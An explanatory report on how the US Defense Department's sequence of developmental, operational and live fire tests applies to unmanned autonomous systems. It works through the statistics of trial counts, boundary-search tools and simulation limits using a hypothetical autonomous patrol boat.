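# How the US Defense Department's sequence of weapon tests applies to unmanned autonomous systems

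## The test stages and the kind of system they were designed for

The United States Department of Defense tests a new weapon system in stages before buying it in quantity. Engineers from the contractor and the government test the design while it is still changing. Later, testers from outside the program give the system to ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew to see whether it does its job in realistic conditions. During both stages, specialists fire munitions at the system to learn what it can survive or, if the system is a munition, fire it at realistic targets. At set points, senior officials decide whether the program continues, and test results are a large part of the evidence they use.

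The department designed this sequence for aircraft, tanks and ships with people inside. It now also buys unmanned systems, which are vehicles and weapons with no person aboard. Some of these are autonomous, meaning that a commander delegates a task, such as watching a strait, and the machine carries it out without continuous human control. The same stages apply in principle, but it is less clear whether they still give officials the knowledge they need. That depends on what each stage was meant to do.

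### Why testing is separate from development

A program manager, the official who runs a weapons program, is responsible for its cost and schedule, and a bad test result threatens both. This is the main argument for having people outside the program run the final tests, and those who make it usually cite two Army weapons as examples.

The Army sent the M-16 rifle to Vietnam in large numbers from 1965. The designers had developed the rifle around one powder, but the Army had since switched the cartridges to another, which left more fouling and made the rifle cycle faster. Many soldiers had no cleaning kit and little training in maintenance, and rifles jammed in firefights. A House subcommittee investigated in 1967 and put much of the blame on the propellant change and the Army's management. The rifle had done well in several earlier tests, but nobody had properly tested it with the new ammunition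 in the hands of troops with so little training.

The Sergeant York was a mobile anti-aircraft gun meant to protect armored units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two 40-millimeter cannon and a radar on an old tank chassis. The Army committed to production in 1982 while the gun was still performing badly. Operational tests in 1985 showed only marginal gains over what the Army already had, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

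A presidential panel criticized the services' operational testing in 1970, and in the following years the services strengthened or set up test agencies outside their development commands. In 1983 Congress went further and, over the Pentagon's objections, created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Director), a civilian who answers to the Secretary of Defense and also reports to Congress. The Sergeant York was in trouble by then but was not cancelled until two years after the law, so it is better evidence of the kind of failure Congress feared than of why Congress acted.

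The program office now manages developmental testing, an operational test agency (a service organization separate from the program office) plans and runs operational tests, and the Director provides oversight. Under the Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (Directive 5000.01, 2020), the Director approves operational and live fire test plans for the largest programs and any others on the oversight list, evaluates the results independently, and advises programs on whether their requirements are testable. According to Inside Defense's *Key Issues Optical clocks Prototype funding SPAFORGEN*, a July 2022 update of the directive requires each military department to keep an independent operational test agency that reports directly to the service chief.

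Keeping developmental and operational testing separate can bring operational testers in late, so that they find problems when a redesign costs most. To avoid this, the department uses integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan events jointly and use the same data. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for realistic testing early in the program, while redesign is still affordable, but keeps a dedicated operational test for questions the shared events have not settled. In its 2020 rules, reproduced in the Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, the department accepted that one form of integration, combining tests with training exercises, is efficient but warned that it raises the risk of missing a significant problem.

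### The 5000-series rules

Directive 5000.01 states principles for all acquisition programs. The Department of Defense last reissued it in September 2020, replacing a 2003 edition, and updated it in 2022. In the 2020 text, the department tells testers to assess technical performance and determine whether systems are operationally effective, suitable, survivable and safe for their intended use. The directive does not set an order of test stages. Program managers have to find that in the subordinate instructions, which the department has reorganized several times.

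For years, Instruction 5000.02 contained almost all of the Pentagon's acquisition rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a 2008 revision, which the Pentagon called its first major change in over five years, added competitive prototyping, reviews of technology maturity, and boards to prevent requirements creep, the addition of new demands to a program already under way. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015) was the last edition on that scale, with one enclosure on developmental testing and another on operational and live fire testing.

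In January 2020 the department replaced it with a framework of under twenty pages, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), which keeps the number 5000.02. The framework offers six pathways. Only one of them, major capability acquisition, runs through the full classic sequence; some of the others let programs field equipment faster under different test demands. The detail went elsewhere:

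- The milestones and phases moved to Instruction 5000.85, the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020).
- Both test enclosures moved to Instruction 5000.89 in November 2020.
- In December 2024 the department took operational and live fire testing out of 5000.89 and gave them their own Instruction, 5000.98.

Developmental testing remained in 5000.89, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists among the governing policies. Someone planning tests for a new unmanned ship on the classic pathway therefore needs 5000.85 for the decisions, 5000.89 for the early tests and 5000.98 for the late ones.

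The framework has changed again. Its June 2022 edition describes the pathways and refers readers to the other instructions, with almost nothing on how to test. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a second change to the framework, dated 8 April 2026, under the new prefix DoWI, where the W stands for War. The department adopted "Department of War" as a secondary title after a presidential executive order, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Issues New IT Category Management Policy*. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force Rolls Out Hegseth's Warfighting Acquisition System*, reported that a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth renamed the acquisition system the Warfighting Acquisition System. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* includes plans to reduce test oversight. However, the university's log lists no revision of 5000.85 after November 2021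 and none of 5000.98 since its issue, so the stages still rest on those two texts.

### From Milestone A to full-rate production

Six kinds of test feed the decisions on a major program.

| Stage | Who runs it | Question it answers | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Contractor and government testers, for the program manager | Does the design meet its technical requirements, and where does it fail? | Design changes, then Milestone C |
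| Early operational assessment | Operational test agency | Is the design heading toward something troops can use? | Approval of requirements, the call for development bids, or Milestone B |
| Operational assessment | Operational test agency | Is the system on course to be effective and suitable? | Milestone C |
| Live fire testing | A service test organization, with plans that the Director approves | What does an attack do to the system and its users, or the weapon to its target? | Design fixes, and any move beyond low-rate production |
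| Initial operational test | Operational test agency, with typical users | Does the system work in its mission, and can units keep it working? | Full-rate production |
| Follow-on operational test | Operational test agency | Have fixes, changes or new conditions altered the answer? | Fielding of fixes and upgrades |

"Effective" here means that typical users can accomplish the mission with the system, and "suitable" means that they can keep it available, reliable and supportable in the field. For example, a boat that tracks every target but breaks down every week is effective but not suitable.

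Boards and staff advise, but one official, the milestone decision authority, makes each decision. For major programs, this is the department's acquisition chief or a service's acquisition executive. Instruction 5000.85 defines a program as major if the department expects to spend more than $525 million on research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars.

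At Milestone A, the authority approves an acquisition strategy and lets the program start maturing its technology. The authority already considers the test strategy, among other things, at this point. In the next phase, competing contractors normally demonstrate new technology in a relevant environment, and a requirements authority validates the document that states what the system must do. The program also works from a Test and Evaluation Master Plan (the test master plan), which sets out its tests, measures and resources. Since 2024, the plan has had to include a key that matches each upcoming decision to the data that will inform it.

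At Milestone B, the department commits to full development. The authority approves a baseline for the program, sets the size of the first production run and records the events the program must complete before Milestone C.

Much of developmental testing takes place between those two milestones. A critical design review establishes an initial technical baseline, and the program then builds prototypes and writes code against it. Testers check whether the result complies with the contract and can meet its key performance parameters, the few requirements that matter most. They report faults to the program manager, who can still have them fixed. In the same phase, operational testers carry out an early operational assessment, which may combine a small test of their own with results from developmental tests that were realistic enough. Under the 2020 rules, a program generally needed at least one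 such assessment to pass Milestone C.

At Milestone C, the authority reviews all of this, along with software maturity, manufacturing risks and evidence that the production design is stable. Approval allows low-rate production to begin. This limited first run supplies units for the initial operational test and gives the factory practice in building them.

The initial operational test comes next. Ordinary units operate and maintain the system in scenarios that the testers derive from its concept of operations, the document describing how forces intend to use it. For programs on the oversight list, the Director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand, and the law sets further conditions. Afterward the Director reports to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and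 suitable for combat. The program may not go beyond low-rate production until the Director has reported, but the report does not have to be favorable. The milestone authority considers it along with control of the manufacturing process, reliability and the state of the support system when deciding whether to approve full-rate production.

Live fire testing starts early in the design and runs alongside the other test stages. Testers begin with components, move up through subsystems and may finish with a complete system, loaded with the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat and with its critical systems running. They aim to finish before the program leaves low-rate production, while a weak bulkhead or an exposed cable is still cheap to change. Much of the governing statute concerns protecting the people on board, which makes it awkward to apply to unmanned systems.

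Ship and spacecraft programs often depart from this pattern. Because each ship or spacecraft costs so much, the program tests the first article and then puts it into service, rather than building a prototype only for testing. The authority may merge Milestones B and C for such programs. Since the exception depends on the price of each article, a large unmanned ship could qualify for it, but a cheap drone could not.

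### Remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous

The differences between "drone," "unmanned" and "autonomous" determine what there is to test, though people often use the words interchangeably.

A person continuously steers a remotely piloted system from another location. Testing it resembles testing a crewed vehicle, except that the radio link and control station can also fail. A semi-autonomous system does parts of the job alone but leaves certain choices to a person. An autonomous system carries out the delegated task and makes the choices within it, though a person may supervise. One vehicle can operate in all three modes in a day. For example, a pilot ashore might steer it out of harbor before software takes over on the open sea. Testing the vehicle in one mode provides little evidence of how it will perform in the others.

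The Defense Department distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. Under the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous, although nobody guides it after launch.

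In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense counts systems as autonomous if they act physically in the world on their own decisions, on land, in water, in the air or in space. They may use machine learning or complex hand-written rules. The department excludes automatic devices without complex rules, and automation that helps a human operator with single tasks.

A hypothetical unmanned patrol boat that finds, classifies and follows other vessels without continuous operator control is an autonomous system. As long as it carries no weapon, it is not an autonomous weapon system, so its testing follows the ordinary stages.

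### The assumptions behind the sequence

The test stages make sense as a sequence only if the system being tested meets certain conditions. The department states some of these in its policy. Others can be inferred from how it runs programs and interprets test results.

1. **Requirements can be written in advance.** This one is policy. Before the department invites bids for full development it wants the requirements to be "firm and clearly stated," and every program needs validated requirements at Milestone B. They are not frozen for good, since the authority may check at the full-rate decision that they are still current. Speed, range and payload fit this scheme easily. "Follow a suspicious vessel at a safe distance" does not, because what is safe depends on the sea, the traffic and what the other captain does next. The Department of Defense concedes in the guidebook that requirements for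 autonomous behavior are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or impossible to test.

2. **A sample of conditions represents the rest.** Policy supplies half of this. In Instruction 5000.98 the Department of Defense asks for operational tests across the full spectrum of natural and man-made environments, extremes included, and across the threats expected in the program's lifetime. No test force can visit all of that, so the same instruction tells testers to use design of experiments and statistical inference, methods for choosing a limited set of trials and drawing conclusions from them. The other half is inference from practice: that performance between the tested points resembles performance at them. For an engine or a hull, physics gives good reason to think so. Software that classifies ships from camera images offers no such assurance, and the guidebook warns that "black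 box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily inspect, lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

3. **A human operator handles surprises.** None of the policy documents puts it this way; it follows from what an operational test measures. The rules call for trained operators, and the result describes operator and machine together. When a crewed patrol boat meets a fishing net that no test scenario included, the helmsman steers around it, and the gap in the test plan never shows up as a failure. Take the helmsman away and the software must observe, interpret, decide and act for itself through the whole range of conditions. The guidebook treats this as a key challenge of testing autonomous systems. It adds that responsibility for safety shifts from the user toward the designer, the developer and the tester, which puts a heavier load on the tests than they carried before.

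4. **The tested article matches the fielded one.** This is policy too, and it is the lesson of the M-16. Instruction 5000.98 requires the operational test to use a system representative of what the department will produce or field. The 2020 wording in the Defense Acquisition University's collection was more exact: the same parts and software items as the low-rate production articles, assembled where possible with the tools and processes intended for full-rate production. For an autonomous system the match would have to extend to things that wording does not name, such as the trained model, the data behind it and the settings that limit what the machine may do.

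5. **The system can be judged alone.** Here practice and the written rules pull apart. In Directive 5000.01 the Department of Defense calls for analysis of systems of systems, sets of separately useful systems that together provide a capability none has alone. In Instruction 5000.98 it wants supporting systems, other units and joint forces present in the test so far as they affect the result. Yet the baseline, the test master plan, the Director's report and the production decision all belong to a single program. The habit of judging one system at a time comes from that arrangement. It does little harm when the neighbors are stable and a crew can work around a poor connection. It does more when, say, twenty boats divide a search area among themselves and the behavior of interest belongs to the group.

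6. **The design is settled at the final test.** The Department of Defense writes this into Instruction 5000.85 twice: development ends when the design is stable, and Milestone C calls for evidence that the production design is stable. For software the department has already loosened the condition. The 2020 rules defined hardware for the initial operational test by its completed design reviews, but software only by "the implementation to date" and a roadmap of what was to come. They also sent upgrades that materially change performance back to the operational test agency after fielding. The 2024 instruction goes a step further and has testers review data they have already accepted, in case later hardware or software changes have affected it. A tank gets such changes now and then. If the example boat receives a retrained classifier every month, testers could face that review every month too.

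## How many trials are enough

Testers can try an autonomous system in only a small fraction of the conditions it will meet in service. They have to choose which conditions to test and how many trials to run in each, then work out what they can conclude from the results. Statisticians have good methods for this, most of them older than autonomous vehicles. These methods still apply, but they often require far more trials than a test range can run.

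### Choosing the conditions

A factor is anything testers vary on purpose, and its levels are the settings they choose for it. For the example boat, visibility might be a factor with two levels, clear and fog. The response is whatever they measure in each trial, such as the distance at which the boat correctly classifies another vessel.

Suppose they also vary the time of day (day or night) and the traffic (light or heavy), which makes eight combinations. In a designed experiment, testers run all eight, or a carefully chosen subset, equally often and in random order. Half the trials then take place in fog and half in clear air, so every trial helps to measure the effect of fog, and the same trials also measure the effects of darkness and traffic. Starting with a clear day in light traffic and changing one thing at a time would waste trials, because most would give information about only one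 factor, and the boat would never face fog and darkness together. A designed experiment can also reveal interactions between factors. For example, fog and darkness might each have little effect on the boat alone but make its camera useless when combined.

The number of trials needed depends on how much risk of error the testers will accept. When they compare two conditions, confidence is the probability that they will find no difference if none exists. Power is the probability that they will detect a real difference of a given size. They can raise both by running more trials.

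The number of trials also depends on what testers record. Suppose they want 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting that fog cuts the boat's success rate from 90% to 80%. If they record only pass or fail, they need about 200 trials in fog and 200 in clear air. If a pass means classifying the other vessel beyond a set distance, and they record the distance at which the boat classifies it, they need only about 80 of each, provided the distances follow a bell curve. *Dealing with Categorical Data Types in a Designed Experiment Part II* (Ortiz, 2014) is a best-practice report on sizing experiments that use pass/fail data.

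### The zero-failure rule

For some behaviors, such as keeping clear of other vessels, officials want to know the success rate. The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the boat only if it succeeds in all of them.

Let R be the success probability that the testers want to show, C the confidence they want, and n the number of trials. If the boat's true success probability is exactly R, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If the boat is worse than that, the chance is smaller still. The testers want an inadequate boat to have at most a 1 − C chance of passing, so they need:

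Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

**n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

To show 99% success at 90% confidence, the testers divide −2.3026 by −0.01005 and get 229.1. They need 230 trials without a failure. The number climbs quickly with the success rate:

| Success rate to show | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
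|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Manufacturers use the same rule. *Where Does the Success-Testing Formula Come From?* (Schenkelberg, 2015) gives the example of a supplier who tests 22 samples without a failure, which by the table supports a claim of 90% reliability at 90% confidence. The documentation for *reliability*, a software library for engineers, works through the 2,995 case for a batch of LEDs and adds that 999 would be enough if each LED ran for three lifetimes instead of one. This assumes that an LED's risk of failing does not change with age. A tester who counted one long boat patrol as several short ones would have to defend a similar assumption about the boat.

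The rule protects the buyer much better than it protects the builder. A boat with a true success rate of 99.5% fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet it has only about a 32% chance of completing 230 trials without a failure. Even a boat that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail the test about one time in five. Testers can permit one failure, but they then need 388 trials to support the same claim. They also have to set the number of permitted failures beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they add trials after each failure until the figures look acceptable.

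Three conditions have to hold before 230 clean trials mean what the formula implies.

1. **The trials are independent.** Ten encounters on one afternoon share the same sea, the same light and perhaps the same miscalibrated sensor. Suppose the testers run ten trials a day for 23 days. In the worst case, where every trial on a given day is bound to turn out the same way, they have 23 independent results, and those support a claim of only about 90%.

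2. **The trials come from the conditions of use.** The 99% is an average over whatever mix of conditions the testers sampled. If 200 of the trials took place in good weather and 30 in fog, the testers can claim only about 93% for fog. If the boat will spend half its service life in fog, the overall 99% is not a claim about its service life at all.

3. **The boat stays the same throughout.** If engineers change the software after trial 150, the remaining 80 trials on their own support about 97%. Whether the first 150 still count depends on what the engineers changed.

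Crewed systems have to meet these conditions too, but a lopsided sample does less damage when a crew can adapt.

One way to need fewer operational trials is to use evidence from earlier tests. For the Director's office, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues developed Bayesian methods that combine contractor, developmental, live fire, simulation and operational results (*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, 2023). A Bayesian analysis starts from what the testers already have reason to believe and updates it with each new result. Suppose the boat made 150 clean runs in developmental testing, and the testers count each as half an operational trial. With no other prior opinion about the boat, they would need 154 clean operational trials instead of about 230. The reduction depends entirely on the weight of one half, and the formula can't show whether that weight is right. If the early runs were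 easy and engineers were standing by, the right weight might be close to zero.

### Ten factors, 59,049 combinations

Testers can manage three factors at two levels each, but a real patrol involves many more factors. They might want three levels each of sea state, visibility, light, rain, current, traffic density, target size, target speed, distance from shore and radio interference. Ten factors at three levels give 3¹⁰, or 59,049 combinations. At one hour per trial, running each combination once would take almost seven years of continuous testing. Showing 99% success separately in each combination would take about 13.6 million trials.

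A list of ten factors is short for an autonomous system. The Department of Defense estimates in its 2025 guidebook that such a system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates. With three levels per factor, 19 factors produce more than a billion combinations, and 26 produce more than two trillion. Groups of vehicles add still more combinations.

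Software testers have long faced the same problem and often use combinatorial testing. They assume that most faults occur when just a few factors coincide, so they look for a small set of runs that includes every pair of levels from any two factors at least once. Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 pairings. A single run covers 45 pairings, so the theoretical minimum is nine runs. A standard 27-run array covers every pairing exactly three times. Covering arrays, which only have to include each pairing at least once, need about 15 runs.

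Running 15 trials instead of 59,049 is often sensible for finding software faults, but the results don't estimate mission success. The array gives rare and common conditions similar weight, unlike a real patrol. It may try a given pairing only once, so if fog and a fast target together defeat the boat one time in five, that run will probably go well. Fifteen runs can also cover at most 56% of the three-way combinations of conditions. Even if the runs were a fair sample of real patrols, 15 successes would show with 90% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 86%.

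Settings between the tested levels also remain a risk, because software can change its behavior abruptly from one setting to the next in a way that a hull would not. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) warn in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* that scripted scenarios and physical trials may miss rare but critical failures that depend on precise combinations of inputs.

### Searching for the edges of good performance

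Testers can also use early results to choose where to test next. If the boat easily handles every encounter in light traffic and fails every one in very heavy traffic, they will learn little from more trials at either extreme. The useful trials are near the performance boundary, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the outcome.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to find such boundaries. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, explain that test ranges can run only a "very limited number of live tests," so the tool searches in simulation for the scenarios most worth taking to the range. It works roughly as follows:

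1. A test engineer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and how to score each run.
2. The tool simulates a batch of scenarios and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenarios it has not yet run.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply or where it has little data, simulates them and updates the model. It repeats this many times.
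4. It groups the results by outcome and returns pairs of nearly identical scenarios that ended differently.

In one of their simulations, an underwater vehicle had to cross a 2-kilometer area containing three square obstacles, reach a goal and get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The researchers gave it simple decision-making software so that there would be boundaries to find. They also tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew, and it covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many runs as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way of spreading runs evenly.

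The advantage shrinks as problems get harder. Adding a third dimension to one of the functions greatly increased the number of runs the search needed, and the example boat has ten dimensions or more. Sorting the results also became harder. One of the two sorting methods identified 87.7% of the samples near a boundary in two dimensions, but only 60.5% in three, despite having three times as many samples to work with. The other method identified 89.2% in three dimensions, but it also flagged some samples that were not near one.

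Randomness is another problem, because the same scenario can end differently from one run to the next. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times with realistic navigation errors. One scenario ended in full success on one run, a safe but incomplete mission on another, and a completed mission with a safety violation on a third. As the researchers added noise to a simplified model of the system, the boundaries between outcomes blurred, until the adaptive search did no better than spacing the tests evenly.

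They avoided much of this problem by recording distances as well as passes and failures. The vehicle had often made the same decision each time, then drifted into a forbidden area because it misjudged its own position. Pass/fail scores made its decisions look erratic, but the distances showed that the decisions were consistent and the navigation was poor, which needs a different repair from erratic decision-making.

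Boundary Explorer brings a similar search to smaller test teams. Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner built it as an add-in for JMP, a commercial statistics program, after reading about the Johns Hopkins work. The user first runs an evenly spread set of simulations. The add-in then compares each run's outcome with those of its five nearest neighbors. If all of them agree, the run is probably far from a boundary. If two or more differ, it is probably close to one, and the add-in proposes new runs halfway between the disagreeing neighbors, plus some random variations nearby. The user simulates those and repeats the process. The developers give the example of an Army convoy in which driverless trucks follow a lead truck driven by a soldier.

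Researchers are still improving these methods. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) presents an algorithm for two-dimensional problems that needed fewer samples than existing adaptive methods on three test functions.

The share of runs that fail in such a search is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in service. Suppose the boat fails in 1% of the conditions it will meet, all of them in dense fog near a harbor mouth. A good search will soon concentrate its runs there, and perhaps a quarter of its runs will fail as a result. A search can also underestimate the failure rate if it misses a whole region of failure. Testers can sometimes correct for these errors by weighting each run according to how often its conditions occur in service, but they need to know those frequencies and have some runs from every region.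 It is simpler to keep two sets of trials, one chosen by search to find faults and one drawn at random from expected use to estimate the success rate.

### Simulated and live trials

Most of these methods require many runs, which in practice means using simulation. The department classifies the parts of a test as live, virtual or constructive. In the live parts, real people use real equipment in a real place. In the virtual parts, real people operate simulated equipment. In the constructive parts, the people and the equipment are both simulated. Testers often mix the three. For example, the real boat might patrol an empty stretch of water while a computer feeds it the radar returns of twenty simulated freighters.

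The Department of Defense guidebook recommends alternating between cheap tests and accurate ones. Testers run large batches of fast simulations, find the conditions where the system neither fails every time nor succeeds easily, and test those conditions again in slower, more realistic tests. If the realistic results disagree with the simulated ones, they look for the flaw in the model, fix it and rerun the batch. Then they widen the scope of the tests and repeat the process.

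The guidebook also says that simulations running faster than real time could examine "trillions of scenarios", but the department acknowledges that some decision-making software runs properly only in real time. If the example boat's software is of that kind and a patrol lasts an hour, a thousand computers can simulate 24,000 patrols a day. They would cover the 59,049 combinations in two and a half days, but a trillion patrols would take more than 100,000 years.

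More runs also don't correct errors in the simulator. A million failure-free simulated patrols are very strong evidence that the boat succeeds in the simulator, but testers have to validate the simulator against live data to use those results as evidence of how the boat will perform at sea. The department wants them to compare the variability of simulated and live results as well as the averages, and to run the system's actual software in the simulation where practical. It also prefers simulators that the government owns, so that the developer's goals do not shape the evaluation.

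Validating the simulator requires its own live trials. If the simulator predicts 95% success in some condition, testers need about 73 live trials in that condition to check the figure to within five percentage points. If it predicts 99%, they need about 380 to check it to within one point.

Live trials are scarce, and safety rules limit which ones testers can run. A range normally clears the area, keeps someone ready to stop the vehicle and forbids encounters that could end in a collision, such as a loaded tanker crossing the boat's bow at night. Software can relax some of these limits. Johns Hopkins APL built a safety tool for AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force. According to ExecutiveGov, the tool sits between a vehicle's autonomy software and its autopilot, monitors the commands and checks for safety violations. This makes riskier trials possible, but when the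 tool intervenes, testers don't see what the vehicle would have done next. They have to decide in advance whether an intervention counts as a failure.

Simulators are likely to be least accurate where testers depend on them most. Engineers tune a simulator with live data, and they have plenty from calm days and wide passing distances but little or none from near-collisions in heavy seas, which they have to leave to simulation. Small modeling errors also matter more near a performance boundary. A five-meter error in the boat's simulated turning circle changes nothing in open water, but in a narrow channel it can make the simulator show a safe pass where the real boat would collide.

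The underwater vehicle experiments show how large the effect can be. With perfect navigation, the simulated boundaries were sharp lines. As Mullins and colleagues increased the navigation drift, the lines spread until the tool classed the entire test space as boundary. A tester using a simulator without drift would have seen clear safe regions that the real vehicle did not have. However, this comparison is between simulations, and the 2017 results came from mathematical functions and a simulated vehicle. Test planners most need to know how closely a simulated boundary matches one in the water, and neither set of results measures that.

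The department is inconsistent about how much simulation can cover. In one part of its guidebook, it credits simulation with covering "all operational conditions and edge cases." Elsewhere it takes a position that is much easier to defend, telling testers to use simulation to complement live testing, not replace it. It warns there of overreliance on simulated results and of a "reality gap" where the simulation leaves out real-world uncertainty.

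### Performance growth curves

The calculations so far describe a system at one moment. During development, managers also want to know whether it is improving and when it will be good enough. The Department of Defense suggests tracking progress with reliability growth curves, which engineers have long used for hardware. Testers count important failures, such as incorrect decisions or losses of control, then plot the count against test time and fit a curve.

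A common choice is a power law, in which the expected number of failures after t hours of testing is:

N(t) = λtᵝ

λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. Failures arrive at a steady rate if β is 1 and become less frequent if it is below 1. Suppose the example boat makes 20 wrong decisions in its first 100 hours of testing and 40 in its first 400. The total doubles while the hours quadruple, so β is 0.5 and λ is 2. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβtᵝ⁻¹, which at 400 hours is one wrong decision every 20 hours. If the requirement is one every 100 hours, the boat should meet it after 10,000 hours of testing, assuming that the engineers keep fixing faults at the same pace. A manager who had planned for 1,000 hours could use this estimate to see early on that the schedule is too short.

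The forecast assumes that later testing resembles earlier testing, and the department cautions that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. Test programs tend to move from easy conditions to hard ones, so the boat's curve might turn upward when it first leaves the harbor, even though its software has improved. If testing stays in the harbor, the curve may look excellent because the engineers have fixed every fault that can appear there.

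It also assumes that fixes mostly work and seldom create new faults. That is reasonable for a cracked bracket, since replacing it does not usually weaken the rudder. But retraining a classifier to recognize fishing boats can make it worse at recognizing ferries, and a smooth curve cannot represent such a sudden change.

The growth testing hours also can't count toward the 230 trials without failure, because growth testing depends on engineers changing the boat and the zero-failure rule requires that it stay the same. A program that wants both a forecast and a demonstrated success rate has to stop making changes at some point and start counting trials from zero.

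## Operational assessment and the test before full production

Growth testing requires engineers to keep changing the design, and they are still working on the system during the operational assessments that follow. The design must then stay fixed for the initial operational test, the last test before full-rate production. Congress has set the conditions for this test by law.

### Assessing an unfinished system

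Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), testers can carry out an early operational assessment without a working system, using program documents, design reviews, contractor data and simulation. They report the risks they find to the program manager and the officials responsible for the requirements. For the example boat, they might notice that the plans call for one sailor ashore to supervise eight boats over a single satellite link, and ask what happens when the link drops, while changing the plan still costs very little.

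A later operational assessment can use a pre-production system. The department wants realistic missions and trained units "to the maximum extent possible," which allows for missing parts. Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but the operational test agency must first accredit the model, or certify it as acceptable for that particular use. A program may need several assessments, which the services also call limited user tests or operational utility evaluations.

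When only some functions are ready, an autonomous system is harder to assess than a conventional one. If a prototype aircraft has no radar yet, testers can still measure how fast it climbs. But suppose an unmanned boat's steering software is ready and its classifier is not, so a sailor watching the camera feed tells the boat which vessels to follow. It follows 95% of them correctly. If the finished classifier picks the right vessel 80% of the time, and the mission fails whenever it picks the wrong one, the mission will succeed about 76% of the time. That figure assumes the boat follows vessels equally well whether or not they are easy to classify.

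The test agency's report gives a preliminary judgment of effectiveness and suitability and identifies shortfalls that the program manager should fix before the next phase. For programs on the oversight list, the Director writes a separate report on whether the testing was adequate, what risks remain and what the program should improve. The official who decides Milestone C can still approve low-rate production after a poor assessment, but will know which faults the first units are likely to have.

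Testers can also use an operational assessment to support early fielding, in which case they judge the system only for a particular theater and use. For example, U.S. Central Command urgently wanted a version of the Global Hawk, a large, high-altitude unmanned surveillance aircraft, that could relay communications around the clock. According to *Global Hawk*, an entry in the 2011 annual report of the Director's office (DOT&E), the Air Force put relay equipment on two aircraft, ran an operational utility evaluation in September 2010 and sent both aircraft to the theater that November.

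The Director published an operational assessment the following July, based on the test results and the first six months of operations. The relay equipment worked well, but the two aircraft initially provided only 36% of the coverage Central Command requested, because they were often unavailable and the ground control station had limitations. Repairs and a better supply of spare parts later raised this to about 50%, and Congress directed the Air Force to convert more aircraft.

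This assessment was useful because it compared the hours of coverage with the hours commanders had asked for. The department does not allow such an assessment to replace the initial operational test of a program on the classic pathway.

### The legal conditions for the initial operational test

Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major program to acquire a weapon system may not go beyond low-rate production until it completes an initial operational test. Section 139 of the same title defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users." The Defense Department adds conditions in Instruction 5000.98, which it can change without asking Congress.

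| Condition | In the statute | In Instruction 5000.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The Director approves the plan and its funding in writing before testing of a major program | The same applies to every program on the oversight list, normally with 30 days' notice |
| Test articles | The Director decides how many a major program needs; the service's test agency decides for other programs | They must represent production units, including their parts, software and maintenance manuals |
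| Users | Typical military users in realistic combat conditions | Trained operators, with all the related systems they need |
| Contractors | Employees of the system's contractor stay out of the test unless they will operate, maintain or support the system in combat | The same limit, without restriction to major programs |
| Simulation | An assessment based only on simulation or documents does not count | Simulation may supplement live data if the model has accreditation |
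| Report | The Director reports to the Secretary and Congress before the full-rate decision | The report includes recommendations |

The requirement for production-representative articles is therefore departmental policy and is not in Section 4171. The statutory rules on contractors and simulation have been stable. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a summary of the code as of the Congress that began in 2025, still includes both.

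A contractor that helped develop or build the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The Director may not hire it as an adviser on the test unless he determines in writing that there are enough safeguards for impartiality. The department's inspector general reviews each of these waivers.

The exception for people who will support the system in combat could matter a great deal for autonomous systems. If the contractor plans to send software engineers to sea with every group of boats, those engineers may take part in the test. The test then measures how the boats perform with engineers nearby, and the Navy will be using them in an untested way if it later leaves the engineers at home.

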